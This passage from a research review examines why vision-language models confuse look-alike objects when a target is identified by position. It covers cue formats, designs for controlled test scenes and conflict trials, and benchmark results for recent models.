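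The form of the cue does affect scores. *ActionLens* (2026) tested five models on 2,000 questions that required telling people in videos apart. It identified the same person with a box drawn on the video, with coordinates or with a phrase such as "leftmost person". All five models scored lowest with coordinates. Qwen3.5-27B scored 67.7 percent with boxes, 62.6 percent with phrases and 57.1 percent with coordinates. InternVL3.5-8B scored 58.7, 52.7 and 39.5 percent, respectively.

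These results make it more plausible that models fail to use MATE's coordinates, especially since those coordinates also include depth. But coordinates were not always the worst cue. On another set of questions about how people interacted, Qwen3.5-27B scored 79.6 percent with coordinates and 73.0 percent with phrases.

Most of the experiments on internal signals used small open models, because researchers need access to a model's internal states to change them. This limitation matters little for the MATE breakdown, which is also about a small open model, and Assouel and colleagues tested a version of the same size. It matters more for larger commercial models, which may represent position differently.

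There is also evidence that models can read position correctly and still give the wrong answer. Cui and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4b to reason step by step about the photographs. It often described the positions correctly but answered about the wrong object. In one case it correctly described a giraffe as above a bird, then answered "above" when the question was about the bird. The prompt lowered its accuracy from 52.7 to 46.4 percent but raised Qwen2-VL-2B's from 60.0 to 75.2 percent.

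*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites a similar finding about depth. When a model's answer followed a misleading cue, a classifier could still recover the correct depth order from the model's visual tokens, and strengthening that information in the tokens changed the answers. The model had the depth information, but the misleading cue overrode it. If the same happens with look-alikes, reading position better would not be enough to remove the errors.

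## Scenes that tell the three explanations apart

The evidence for each explanation comes from different models, pictures and questions, so it is hard to say which explanation accounts for the most look-alike errors. A fair comparison needs one set of generated images in which the experimenter controls every object's attributes and position. No published study seems to have run the whole test proposed here, but researchers have tried most of its parts.

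### Two earlier test sets

A scene can't test whether a model uses position if the attributes alone give the answer. *CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem in generated descriptions of simple solids. The original generator included each of four attributes with probability one half. Most descriptions therefore mentioned several attributes, which left so few candidates that a system could often find the right object from the attributes alone. The revised generator counts how many objects fit each combination of attributes, picks one of those counts at random, and then picks a combination that fits that many objects.

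Spatial order, as in "second from the left", was the hardest cue for the systems of the time. One of them, RMI, marked the area of the picture that a description referred to. Its score for matching the true area, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.91 for descriptions without such a phrase and 0.27 for descriptions with one. Liu and colleagues suspect that these phrases are difficult because they depend on the whole scene, whereas colour belongs to a single object. The scores measure how well a system located the target, not whether its errors fell on look-alikes.

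In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Kreiss and colleagues (2021) chose each distractor to induce a particular mistake. A network reads a command such as "walk to the red square that is in the same row as a blue circle" and produces a series of moves on a six-by-six grid. Some distractors differ from the target in one attribute, and others satisfy only one of the relations in a longer command. On commands with two relations, an older type of network got 52.8 percent right with these distractors and 89.8 percent with random ones, though its score with the chosen distractors varied widely between training runs. A stronger network's score barely changed, at 96.9 percent with the chosen distractors and 98.0 percent with random ones.

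They also checked gSCAN, the test set they were improving on. One part was supposed to require both colour and shape, but only 62.7 percent of its examples did. Colour alone was enough in 25.2 percent and shape alone in 10.6 percent.

ReaSCAN has its own limits as a test of look-alike errors. The stronger network received the objects' attributes as binary codes, so it didn't have to recognize them in a picture. The score also required every move to be correct, so a wrong turn on the way to the right object counted as a failure, just as going to the wrong object did.

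### Building the scenes

Besides look-alikes, the new scenes need two other kinds of distractor. Partial matches differ from the target in exactly one of the described attributes, and unrelated objects share none of them. A factorial design uses every combination of the levels in this table.

| What varies | Levels |
|---|---|
| Number of look-alikes | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Number of partial matches | 0, 1 or 2 |
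| Number of unrelated objects | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Distance from the target to the nearest look-alike | near, medium or far |

Distance applies only to scenes with a look-alike, so there are 63 combinations. Forty scenes per combination would make 2,520 in total, of which 1,080 would contain exactly one look-alike. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design for their search experiments, crossing nine mixtures of distractors with seven object counts and other factors to make 6,300 images.

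The design separates the effect of similarity from the effect of crowding. It compares a scene that has two partial matches and no unrelated objects with a scene that has two unrelated objects and no partial matches. Both scenes have the same number of objects, so if the model does worse in the first, the shared attributes are responsible.

Crowding alone can make a model miss many more objects. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked models to find every copy of a symbol in architectural drawings. Packing eight sections of a drawing into one request, without shrinking them, cut the share of symbols that GPT-5.6 found from 77 to 47 percent.

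Results from Alonso and colleagues hint that distance matters. When Qwen2.5-VL chose an object with a mismatched attribute in MATE's coordinates-only scenes, 70 percent of the time that object was closer to the target than the other objects with the same overlap were on average. The new scenes should vary left-to-right distance separately from distance in depth, because a model may judge one well and the other badly.

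Each picture should also appear twice, once with a question about the target and once with a question about its look-alike. *SpatiaLab* reports that models tend to favour large, bright or central objects. A model that always chose the brighter of two cubes would get one question right in each pair and score 50 percent, the same as guessing. Only a model that used the position could reliably get both right.

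A third version of the question should leave out the position. Dong and colleagues used a similar deletion test, but they removed details at random. Without the position, no model should choose the target more often than the look-alike. If one does, the scenes reveal the target in some other way.

### Four ways to give the position

The same picture can go with several position cues: a word such as "leftmost", a cell in a grid, a pair of coordinates, or a marker drawn on the image. All of them must pick out the same object.

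If a sphere is further left than any cube, "the leftmost small metal cube" is still clear to most readers, but a model might pick something at the far left of the picture. The safest arrangement for "leftmost" therefore puts the target furthest left in the whole scene. The instructions for writing descriptions in *RefBench-PRO* (2025) require a check that a position clue fits the target and no other object.

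The form of the cue can change a score greatly. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (Frontera Del Valle, 2026) reports a test in which models saw 200 photographs and had to say which of nine places a named object was in. Only the descriptions of the places changed, not the places themselves. Random guessing would score 11 percent.

| Model | Names such as "top left" | Coordinates from 0 to 999 | Pixel coordinates |
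|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | about 5.5% | about 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0% | 19.0% | 13.5% |

The two Qwen models score the same when the places have names, but either can score far higher than the other depending on the coordinate format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model in the MATE breakdown, does fairly well with pixel coordinates. It scores below chance on the 0-to-999 scale, which suggests that it misread those numbers rather than ignored them.

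MATE uses neither system. Its depth values increase towards the camera, the reverse of the usual meaning of "depth", so a model that used the usual meaning would choose the wrong look-alike whenever the two differed mainly in depth. Scores well below 50 percent on such pairs would reveal this mistake. A simple first experiment would be to repeat MATE's coordinates-only questions with pixel coordinates, which the same model can apparently use.

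The losses in the table arose when coordinates were the answer options. When Frontera Del Valle put a pixel coordinate in the question and asked which object was there, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 92.5 percent, against 96.0 percent with a place name. This small gap doesn't establish that coordinates in a question do little harm, because the model may have answered without using the position. It still scored 93.5 percent when a wrong place name accompanied the coordinate, so it may simply have recognised which of the six possible answers was in the photograph. Recognition alone would not be enough if the picture also contained a look-alike.

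If a drawn marker, such as an arrow, points at the target, the model doesn't have to interpret words or numbers. The marker also gives the target a visible feature that no other object has, like one green circle among red ones, so it could remove errors caused by interference as well as errors caused by poor reading. It is mainly useful as a control, because a model that still fails with the arrow has some other difficulty with the task.

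### Checking what the model can read

The experimenter has to know how well a model identifies attributes and positions before drawing conclusions from its choices. Attributes can be checked by asking for the shape, size and material of single objects in the test scenes. Position is best checked by asking about the two objects that the model must later choose between. If the target is red and the look-alike is blue, the experimenter could ask, "Which is further left, the red object or the blue one?" Colour makes both objects easy to find, so the answer depends mostly on how well the model identifies their positions.

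The experimenter should run this check in two kinds of scene, one with the two look-alikes and one with two quite different objects in the same places, because Assouel and colleagues found that position signals weaken when objects share features. A model could pass a check that used only distinct objects and still fail at the same skill in the main test.

The model must also be able to read the cue. To test this for coordinates, one could ask it whether a given pair of numbers refers to the left or right half of the picture. Another check, from Frontera Del Valle, attaches a wrong place name to every coordinate and records which one the model follows. When the scale ran from 0 to 999, Qwen3-VL-4B followed the coordinate 45 percent of the time and the name 14 percent. With pixel coordinates, it followed the coordinate 16 percent of the time and the name 25 percent. The check shows whether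 a coordinate influences the model's choice, but it did not predict accuracy with two other ways of writing the options.

Frontera Del Valle also compared formats only for models that beat guessing by at least 20 points on the easiest format. The same rule makes sense here, because if a model cannot choose between two look-alikes even with "leftmost", we cannot learn anything about coordinates from its equally poor score with them.

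Small objects can make all of these checks unreliable. Shi and colleagues measured how many image patches wide an object must be for a model to find it. The width at which models found half the objects ranged from under 0.3 to 1.28 patches. The researchers recommend at least 1.5 patches, which is about 48 pixels for GPT and Qwen models and 42 for Claude. Perspective makes objects at the back of a picture look smaller, so an error that seems to be about depth might occur because the distant object is too small. The smallest object at the back should therefore exceed the recommended width, and it may need to be larger still for a model to judge whether its surface is shiny.

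### Tying each answer to one object

The question should ask for something that differs for every object in the scene. If the target and its look-alike are both green, the answer "green" does not show which one the model chose. Colour works because MATE already uses eight colours and the largest scenes have seven objects, so each object can have its own.

Models do not all use the same colour names. Frontera Del Valle asked five models to name the colours around a colour wheel and got five different sets of names, only one of which included red. Each model should therefore name the test colours beforehand, so that the scoring can accept its own names for them.

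Answers that match no object need their own category. Burden and colleagues found that the large Llama 3.2 model had surprisingly high errors in locating even the most obvious circles, because many of its replies were not valid coordinates. Counting such replies as wrong choices would confuse a formatting problem with a failure to find the object. Frontera Del Valle reports making this kind of mistake five times, each time rating a capable model as incapable because the scoring program was written for a different answer format.

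If the test includes a text list, as MATE does, the order of its entries matters too. A model might pick the first large metal cylinder in the list. This habit would look like skilful use of position if the target came first in most lists, or like a preference for overlap if the look-alike did. Shuffling the entries for every question removes the bias, and recording their order lets researchers measure the habit.

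### A worked example with hypothetical numbers

Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 different scenes, each with one look-alike, and the position cue is a pair of coordinates. These results are invented:

| Object chosen | Answers |
|---|---|
| Target | 600 |
| Look-alike | 310 |
| Partial match | 60 |
| Unrelated object or no object | 30 |

The model is right 60 percent of the time. The fair comparison is with 50 percent, because a model that read every attribute correctly but ignored position would be choosing at random between the target and its look-alike. Comparing it with a random choice among all the objects makes the model look much better, since in scenes of up to seven objects that choice could be right as little as 14 percent of the time.

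The **tie-break rate** makes this comparison. It is the number of times the model chose the target, divided by the number of times it chose either the target or the look-alike:

600 / (600 + 310) = 65.9%

The margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is

1.96 × √(0.659 × 0.341 / 910) = 3.1 percentage points

The true rate is probably between 62.8 and 69.0 percent, clearly above the 50 percent expected by chance. With two look-alikes in each scene, the rate expected by chance would be 33 percent.

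Research on shape and texture uses the same kind of ratio. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) uses 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. It defines a model's shape bias as the number of times the model chose the shape, divided by the number of times it chose either the shape or the texture. It also reports how often the model chose either one, because the ratio can be high even when it covers only a few answers. In the invented example, the tie-break rate covers 91 percent of the answers.

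The margin of error assumes that each answer comes from a different scene. Zhang and colleagues showed the models each image ten times, adding a different number of dots to the prompt each time. This gives a steadier result for each image, but ten answers about one image provide less information than answers about ten different images. The paired questions proposed above raise the same problem. Shi and colleagues address it by resampling whole images instead of single answers when they estimate uncertainty.

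A rate of 65.9 percent shows that the model uses position to some extent, but not why it uses position so little. The reading checks test whether the model can say which of the two objects is nearer the given coordinates. If it can do so only 66 percent of the time, it is already using everything it reads. If it can do so 95 percent of the time, it fails to use some of that information when choosing, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

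The counts also give the weights in the scoring formula. The model chose the target 1.94 times as often as the look-alike, so wₚ multiplied by the gap in closeness is ln 1.94, or 0.66. If every scene also contained one partial match, as far from the described place as the look-alike, position would favour neither the partial match nor the look-alike, and the ratio of 310 to 60 would depend only on the mismatched attribute. The natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.64, would then be the weight wₖ averaged over the attributes. Being in the wrong place would therefore count against an object less than half as much as having one wrong attribute.

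Suppose that "leftmost" replaces the coordinates in the same pictures, and the tie-break rate rises to 95 percent. The model can evidently use position, which rules out a general tendency to ignore it. The objects are exactly as similar as before, so interference within the picture is also unlikely, and the problem must lie in the coordinates.

Even then, the model may either be unable to work out where the coordinates point or have learned to give numbers little weight. The second explanation is more likely if the model correctly places the same coordinates in the left or right half of the picture 95 percent of the time. Since "leftmost" describes only horizontal position, the result would not show whether the model can judge depth.

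### Conflict trials

When the description is true of the target, a look-alike can match it at most as well as the target does. A test to distinguish matching by attribute overlap from choosing by position therefore needs a description that is wrong about the target, so that the look-alike can match it better.

In a conflict trial, the question gives an object's true position but one false attribute. Suppose a small metal cube stands at the front left and a small rubber cube at the back right, and the question is "What colour is the small rubber cube at the front left?" The front cube matches the position and two of the attributes, while the back cube matches all three attributes but not the position. If the model were counting overlapping attributes, it would choose the back cube every time.

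With the weights from the worked example, position favours the front cube by 0.66 and material favours the back cube by 1.64, a net advantage of 0.98 for the back cube. The model should then choose the front cube in about 27 percent of the trials in which it chooses either cube. A very different figure would mean that the model does not simply add up its cues as in the formula.

Without further instructions, neither choice is a mistake. A person might reasonably think the speaker had confused front with back. The question therefore has to specify which cue to trust, for example "The position is always correct, but one other detail may be wrong." This makes the front cube the right answer. A second set of trials should use the opposite instruction, that the attributes are correct and the position may be wrong. A model that chooses correctly in both sets can read both cues and change how much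 it relies on each. If a model passed the reading checks but chooses the back cube under both instructions, that is strong evidence of a fixed preference for attributes.

A third set without any instruction would show what the model does by default. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes experiments with and without an instruction to combine two cues. In one, models estimated the position of a marker on a line from an image and a text that disagreed slightly, so the researchers could calculate how much weight the models gave each cue.

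Another of their experiments used pictures of objects in unusual colours and asked, for example, "What color is the banana inside the box?" The models reported the colour in the picture for 64 to 79 percent of the clear images. When the researchers made the colour harder to see, the object's usual colour influenced five of the six models more. The same method would work with the cubes. If the lighting made metal and rubber harder to tell apart, a model that weighed its cues by reliability would choose the front cube more often, whereas one that followed a fixed rule would not.

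Researchers have already written false descriptions for other purposes. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) gives instructions to change only one word of a description if possible. Its scoring records whether a model corrects the false detail, which is also a sensible response to a conflict trial. Liu and colleagues tested a much older system of their own on 10,000 descriptions that fitted nothing in the picture. It rejected just over a quarter of them by marking no object, although its training had included no such descriptions.

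The analysis therefore needs separate counts for the front cube, the back cube, a correction, and any other response. When an image and a text suggest different answers, *Beyond What They Say* (2026) counts how often each is chosen. It also notes that a model can avoid a misleading suggestion by choosing another wrong answer, and that the choice alone does not show whether the model detected the problem.

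### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the result that each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the look-alike errors.

| Test | Shortcut | Interference | Weak position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly which object is further left | Accurate | Accurate for distinct objects, poor for look-alikes | Poor for both, if the image is the problem |
| Replacing coordinates with "leftmost" | Little change | Little change | Large improvement, if the coordinates are the problem |
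| Adding partial matches | No change in the tie-break rate | Tie-break rate falls | No change in the tie-break rate |
| Showing each object in a separate image | Little change | Large improvement | Little change |
| Telling the model to trust the position in conflict trials | Still follows the attributes | Better when objects are shown separately | Better with an easier position cue |
| Training on a few hundred scenes where overlap misleads | Large improvement, also with other position cues | Small improvement | Improvement mainly with the cue used in training |

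The table omits the distance between look-alikes because all three explanations predict fewer errors when the objects are far apart. An extreme distance can still help rule out poor reading. If the two cubes are at opposite ends of the picture, and the model can identify each one but still chooses between them almost at random, poor reading is not a plausible cause.

The most direct test of interference is to show each object in a separate image, alone on a full-sized copy of the background and in its original place. This removes the other objects without changing the object's position or apparent size. A close crop would be worse because it removes the information about where the object stood, and it may also enlarge the object. Adding the position as text would turn the task into matching text with text, which could help a model that is bad at judging positions in pictures.

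Each of these images should go in its own request, because several images in one request might still interfere with each other. The model would rate how well each object fits the description. It would rate the target and the look-alike about equally if it had learned to rely on attributes, but it should rate the target higher if interference had caused its errors.

The training test needs scenes in which the object that shares the most attributes with the description is not reliably the target. Either the scene contains a look-alike, or the description gives the right position but one false attribute. One copy of the model should train on these scenes, and a second copy on the same number of scenes without look-alikes or false details. Both copies would get used to the pictures and the form of the questions, but only the first would need position to find the target. If the first copy improved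 more, the difference would be due to practice in using position rather than familiarity with the task.

That practice could still improve either the model's rule or its reading. Testing with a cue absent from training helps to separate the two. If a model trained only with coordinates also got better at using grid cells, it would probably have learned to give position more weight. If not, it would more likely have learned to read coordinates. Burden and colleagues saw a similar limit after training GPT-4o to find a 2 among 5s of the same colour. The model also got better at finding a T among Ls, but not at finding a digit that differed from the others only in its combination of colour and shape.

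More than one explanation may be right. Suppose putting the objects in separate images raised the tie-break rate from 66 to 80 percent, and using "leftmost" as well raised it to 95 percent. Both interference and poor reading of the coordinates would be contributing.

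## Recent models and real photographs

No published study seems to have repeated MATE's coordinates-only questions on the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unclear whether they still choose look-alikes. The original result came from one small open model from early 2025. Newer models do much better on many related tasks, but this problem may remain. The closest evidence comes from crowded photographs and from tests of how well newer models judge position.

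### One object among dozens of its kind

Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, tested vision-language models (also called MLLMs) on pictures full of similar things, such as people in a crowd or plants in a room. Their benchmark, MIMO-Bench, has 3,402 multiple-choice questions about the attributes of one object and 400 counting questions. One description identifies a plant by the yellow and white stripes on its pot, and others identify a person by who is standing closest to whom. By an automatic count, the average target shares its picture with 47.7 other objects of its type, compared with about 4 in Ref-Adv. The count includes many objects that nobody would confuse with the target, so it measures crowding better than similarity.

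Some of the pictures are photographs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the rest. The table shows scores on the attribute questions.

| | Photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.5% | 36.4% |
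| Always giving the most common answer | 34.3% | 34.3% |

GPT-5 did best on the photographs but scored 36.5 points below people. The two newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did far better on generated pictures than on photographs. Mundra and colleagues could not explain this gap. Shuffling or changing the answer options moved these two models' scores by at most 3 points. MATE consists entirely of generated pictures, so a new model could do well on it and still have trouble with photographs.

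Low scores on MIMO-Bench do not show that models prefer look-alikes, because Mundra and colleagues did not record which object each wrong answer belonged to, or how many attributes that object shared with the target. They also did not include a set of questions in which only position identified the target.

Two results suggest that models sometimes choose the wrong object. First, models got a pillow's type wrong 26 percent of the time but its colour wrong 78 percent of the time. One possible reason is that neighbouring pillows are often of the same type, so a model that looks at the wrong pillow can still name the type correctly. Second, on counting questions where nothing in the picture fitted the description, models correctly answered zero only a third of the time, and on average they counted about one object. They may have been counting objects that fitted part of the description, but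 the benchmark has few questions of this kind.

### Marking the target or hiding its rivals

To find out what made the questions hard, Mundra and colleagues tested open models on altered versions of 800 of the attribute questions. In one version, they replaced the description with a box or outline drawn on the target. In the others, they kept the description but changed the area outside a 512-pixel square around the target. They turned this area grey, blurred it, or used an image generator to paint out only the objects in it that were of the target's type.

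Five models took every version. The table shows each model's original score and how many points it gained from each change.

| Model | Original score | Target marked | Surroundings grey | Surroundings blurred | Similar objects painted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.2% | +25.5 | +16.9 | +10.1 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | 36.1% | +13.2 | +17.1 | +12.7 | +18.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 35.4% | +11.2 | +7.1 | +10.1 | +12.1 |
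| InternVL3-8B | 37.3% | +8.6 | +6.7 | +6.3 | +3.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 39.2% | +6.0 | +7.9 | +4.2 | +5.5 |
| Average | 37.4% | +12.9 | +11.1 | +8.7 | +7.9 |

Marking the target spares the model from understanding the description and finding the object. It helped all 11 models tested this way, by 15.5 points on average, and helped most when the description was complicated. But even then, no model scored above about 65 percent. The remaining errors could come from misreading the marked object's attributes or from the marker altering the picture.

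Greying the surroundings keeps the target at its original size and removes many competing objects, but it also reveals roughly where the target is. Painting out similar objects reveals much less about the target's location, so it is a better test of whether those objects cause errors. InternVL3-14B gained 18.4 points from painting them out, more than from having the target marked, as the interference explanation would predict. Qwen3-VL-8B gained nothing from painting them out but 25.5 points from the marker, so its main difficulty was probably working out which object the description meant.

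The two models may therefore make errors for different reasons. However, some descriptions identify a person by the people nearby, so painting those people out would make the description harder to follow and could hide some of the benefit of having fewer other people to choose from. The image generator may also leave visible flaws.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model closest to the one in the MATE breakdown, gained only 0.3 points when the researchers painted out similar objects outside a larger, 1,024-pixel square. They did not report its result for the smaller square.

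Cropping helped this model much more. In a separate test, Mundra and colleagues cropped each picture to a window around the target that kept the other objects mentioned in the description. With a 512-pixel window, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 35.8 to 47.6 percent, and the average for 13 models rose from 39.5 to 48.9 percent. With a 768-pixel window, the average rose to 48.2 percent. Cropping removes competing objects but also makes the target larger relative to the picture, so either change could explain the gain. The cropped test also leaves out about 7 percent of the descriptions because no crop could include everything they mentioned.

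### Finding the object and still answering wrongly

Mundra and colleagues also tested whether models could find the target at all. They drew boxes around four objects and asked six small open models which box contained the object described. The models were right 53 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Many errors on MIMO-Bench come from misreading the right object. When the models answered both questions together, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the correct attribute 34.8 percent of the time after choosing the right box and 31.4 percent of the time otherwise. The difference was largest for InternVL3.5-14B, at 46.3 against 29.1 percent. On MATE, by contrast, Qwen2.5-VL usually read an object correctly but had chosen the wrong one.

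The models did far worse when they had to give the target's location as coordinates from 0 to 1,000. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 8.3 percent of the time, about the same as guessing among the labelled objects. This score probably understates its ability to find the target, because it also did badly with a similar scale in Frontera Del Valle's test.

### When a description fits several candidates

A description can also fit two objects to different degrees. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studies this using dialogues from a guessing game in which one player describes a target to another. The picture shows either three patches of colour or three grids of nine patches each. Given the picture and the dialogue, the model outputs whether the target is on the left, in the middle or on the right.

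In one game, the description is the single word "orange". Two of the patches could be called orange, but most people would call one of them red when they see it next to the other patches, so the other must be the target. Qwen2-VL-72B chose correctly, while all four models from the LLaVA family chose wrongly. Strict filtering would not help because "orange" rules out neither patch, so a model has to compare how well the word fits each one.

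Qwen2-VL-72B was the best open model tested. It nearly matched people on single patches (87.5 against 90.0 percent) but fell well behind on grids (66.5 against 92.7 percent). The human players had an advantage because they could ask for clarification before choosing.

Similar colours explain little of the gap between the model and people on grids. The model's score fell by only 7 points, from 70.2 to 63.2 percent, when the colours were similar instead of very different. Even with very different colours, it scored about 26 points below people. It seems to have had more trouble with the arrangement of the patches than with telling them apart.

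The models also tended to repeat position words from the dialogue. One player described a grid by saying "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue", meaning the grid's bottom right patch. The grid was on the left of the picture, but all eight models whose answers Junker and colleagues list for this example said "right". They applied the position word to the grid's place in the picture instead of the patch's place in the grid. A model could make a similar mistake on MATE by using the left-right coordinate as if it measured depth.

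### Where people filter and small models do not

Search experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that people and models handle partial matches differently. The three small Google models they tested made errors in under 5 percent of pictures when the target had a unique colour, however many objects there were. When only a combination of features distinguished the target from several kinds of distractor, the error rate reached 40 to 50 percent in the most crowded pictures, about as bad as guessing. In the hardest condition, with 3D cubes and spheres, the models missed the target in up to 79 percent of the pictures that contained it.

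Adding the blue circles made the search for a yellow square harder for the models but easier for people. In a picture with 128 objects, it cuts the number of yellow circles from 64 to 42. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people filtered by color first and then checked the shapes of only the yellow objects. The models did not seem to benefit from the smaller number of yellow objects.

People also took longer and made fewer errors when the target was absent, because they could keep looking until they were fairly sure. The models could not do this, since the researchers had them answer immediately. The target's position made little difference to the models, whereas people found it more easily near the centre of the screen. The models' result is weak evidence against a general bias towards central objects, because none of the pictures contained a look-alike.

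These models date from 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Wick's letter searches suggest that stronger models have largely overcome this difficulty, at least in simple pictures.

### Newer models are better at left and right than at depth

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared six recent models on 55 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 percent on spatial reasoning in flat pictures, about the same as people (95.8 percent). It scored 93.1 percent at locating described objects in a picture, close to people's 96.2 percent, but 73.8 percent at locating them in 3D scenes, where people scored 95.0 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.0 percent in flat pictures and 63.1 percent in 3D.

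A recent model might therefore do well on look-alikes placed side by side and badly on look-alikes at different depths. This is only a prediction, because Rasheed and colleagues did not test look-alikes, but it is another reason to score the two arrangements separately.

*CueClash* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 600 questions about the 3D relations between objects. The model was right 96.3 percent of the time when the objects' positions in the flat picture suggested the correct answer, and 75.0 percent when they suggested the wrong one. When the model received the objects' ground coordinates instead of a picture, these figures were 98.7 and 92.3 percent. Since it could reason well with coordinates, most of the extra errors on misleading pictures came from judging the scene by the objects' positions in the flat picture.

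MATE requires a model to match coordinates to a picture, and the picture seems to be the harder part for this model. The errors in *CueClash* were also systematic, whereas the simplest form of the weak-position explanation assumes random misreadings. A model that relied on the flat picture would consistently choose the target in some arrangements of look-alikes and choose the wrong object more often in others.

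### Misleading views of the same room

Even the strongest models can pick a wrong option that looks right on the surface. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Space or Not*, gave models four views of a computer-generated room and asked which one didn't belong. Three views show the same room, and the fourth shows it after a change, such as the removal of an object.

The researchers made some of the unchanged views misleading. In one question, a basketball is missing from two views. One shows the spot where the ball should be, so somebody must have removed the ball, but the other does not show that spot, so the ball may still be there. A model that only checked which views contained a ball could not tell these two views apart.

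In a pilot study with 100 questions, models spread their errors about evenly over the three unchanged views when no view was misleading. When the researchers included a misleading view, it drew over half of the errors, and its share was more than 30 percentage points above that of either other view.

Cao and colleagues then replaced the misleading view with a clear frontal one. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 100 percent when an object was removed or two objects were swapped, and nearly 100 percent when an object's appearance changed. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5, scored at least 80 percent on all three kinds of change. But the new view also showed the models directly how the room should look, so the improvement cannot be attributed to removing the misleading view alone.

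The experiment shows that one plausible wrong option can account for most of a recent model's errors. That option is a whole view of a room, so the experiment doesn't show that these models would choose a look-alike object.

On the full benchmark of 1,000 questions, people scored 83.3 percent, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 39.7 percent, and the other five models scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Astra Pro's score depended on the kind of change. It found 92.1 percent of swaps, a task that requires tracking which object stood where, but only 27.2 percent of moved objects and 7.2 percent of rotated ones.

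Astra Pro answered 4 of 20 questions about moved objects correctly when given advice on how to compare the views, and 14 when also given the exact position and direction of each camera. Training on 700 questions with their answers raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on new rooms from 21.9 to 33.3 percent, and training that also explained each answer raised it to 41.8 percent. The image encoder stayed fixed during training, so the language model must have learned to make better use of the image information it already received.

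## Whether inspecting objects one by one removes the errors

People keep similar objects apart by attending to them one at a time. A vision-language model can do something similar by describing or pointing to each object before it answers. This should reduce errors caused by interference, because fewer features from other objects can mix with those of the object being inspected. It would not necessarily remove a learned shortcut, since a model could describe every object correctly and still choose by attributes alone. If a model misreads position, inspecting objects one by one would help only if it made the model read position more accurately.

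For example, a model with a position weight of 1.1 that blends the positions of two look-alikes would choose the right one about 62 percent of the time, and inspecting them separately could raise that to 75 percent. If the errors came from a low position weight instead of blending, separate inspection would leave accuracy at 62 percent.

Even if inspecting objects one by one reduced the errors, weak position signals could still be the cause. Assouel and colleagues found that these signals were weaker when objects shared features, so separate inspection might help by making position easier to read.

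### Asking for steps

The simplest method is to ask the model to work in steps, but there is some reason to doubt that this is enough. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) proposes that models fail at many visual tasks because they cannot work through a picture in sequence. It reports that they do worst where people take longest to respond, across different models and ways of prompting.

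Alonso and colleagues tried step-by-step prompting on MATE, telling each model to follow the steps that people use and to write down the object's attributes along the way. The table shows the scores with this prompt and how they differ from the scores with the ordinary prompt.

| | All scenes | Change | Ten objects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | | 95.8% | |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.2% | +2.9 | 70.5% | +4.5 |
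| GPT-4o | 82.8% | +5.0 | 64.6% | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.9% | −1.2 | 62.8% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 72.9% | −1.8 | 54.2% | +0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 72.5% | +5.1 | 53.2% | +5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.7% | +29.2 | 36.3% | +24.1 |
| Molmo | 45.1% | +25.5 | 31.5% | +19.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.0% | −15.2 | 29.7% | −8.4 |

The prompt helped the three commercial models a little and did not help Qwen2.5-VL, the model in the look-alike breakdown. Llama 3.2 and Molmo made large gains, but these may have little to do with choosing between objects, because many of their wrong answers under the ordinary prompt matched nothing in the scene. All the models still did much worse with ten objects.

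These averages don't show whether look-alike errors decreased. If about a quarter of the questions depend on coordinates alone, GPT-4o's 5-point gain could come entirely from a 20-point gain on those questions or entirely from the other questions.

The prompt also demonstrated the use of position poorly. One of its worked examples describes a red cylinder that can be identified only by its coordinates. It gives them to 16 decimal places as if they had been read off the picture, which nobody could do. A model that imitated the example would have to choose an entry in the list before copying its coordinates into the description, so the written reasoning would not guide the choice.

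Alonso and colleagues also tested VL-Rethinker, a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained to reflect on its own reasoning. It scored 75.7 percent when going from picture to list, the same as the original model, and 83.4 percent in the other direction, compared with 84.5 percent for the original. They conclude that self-reflection adds nothing on this task. But they used the ordinary prompt, which tells the model not to add any text to its answer, so VL-Rethinker may have done little reasoning.

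### Training a model to point

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer at once and another to inspect objects one at a time, writing each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. The second copy's output for a picture might start with a teal arrow at 38.3, 90.6, followed by a brown cloud at 41.0, 55.5.

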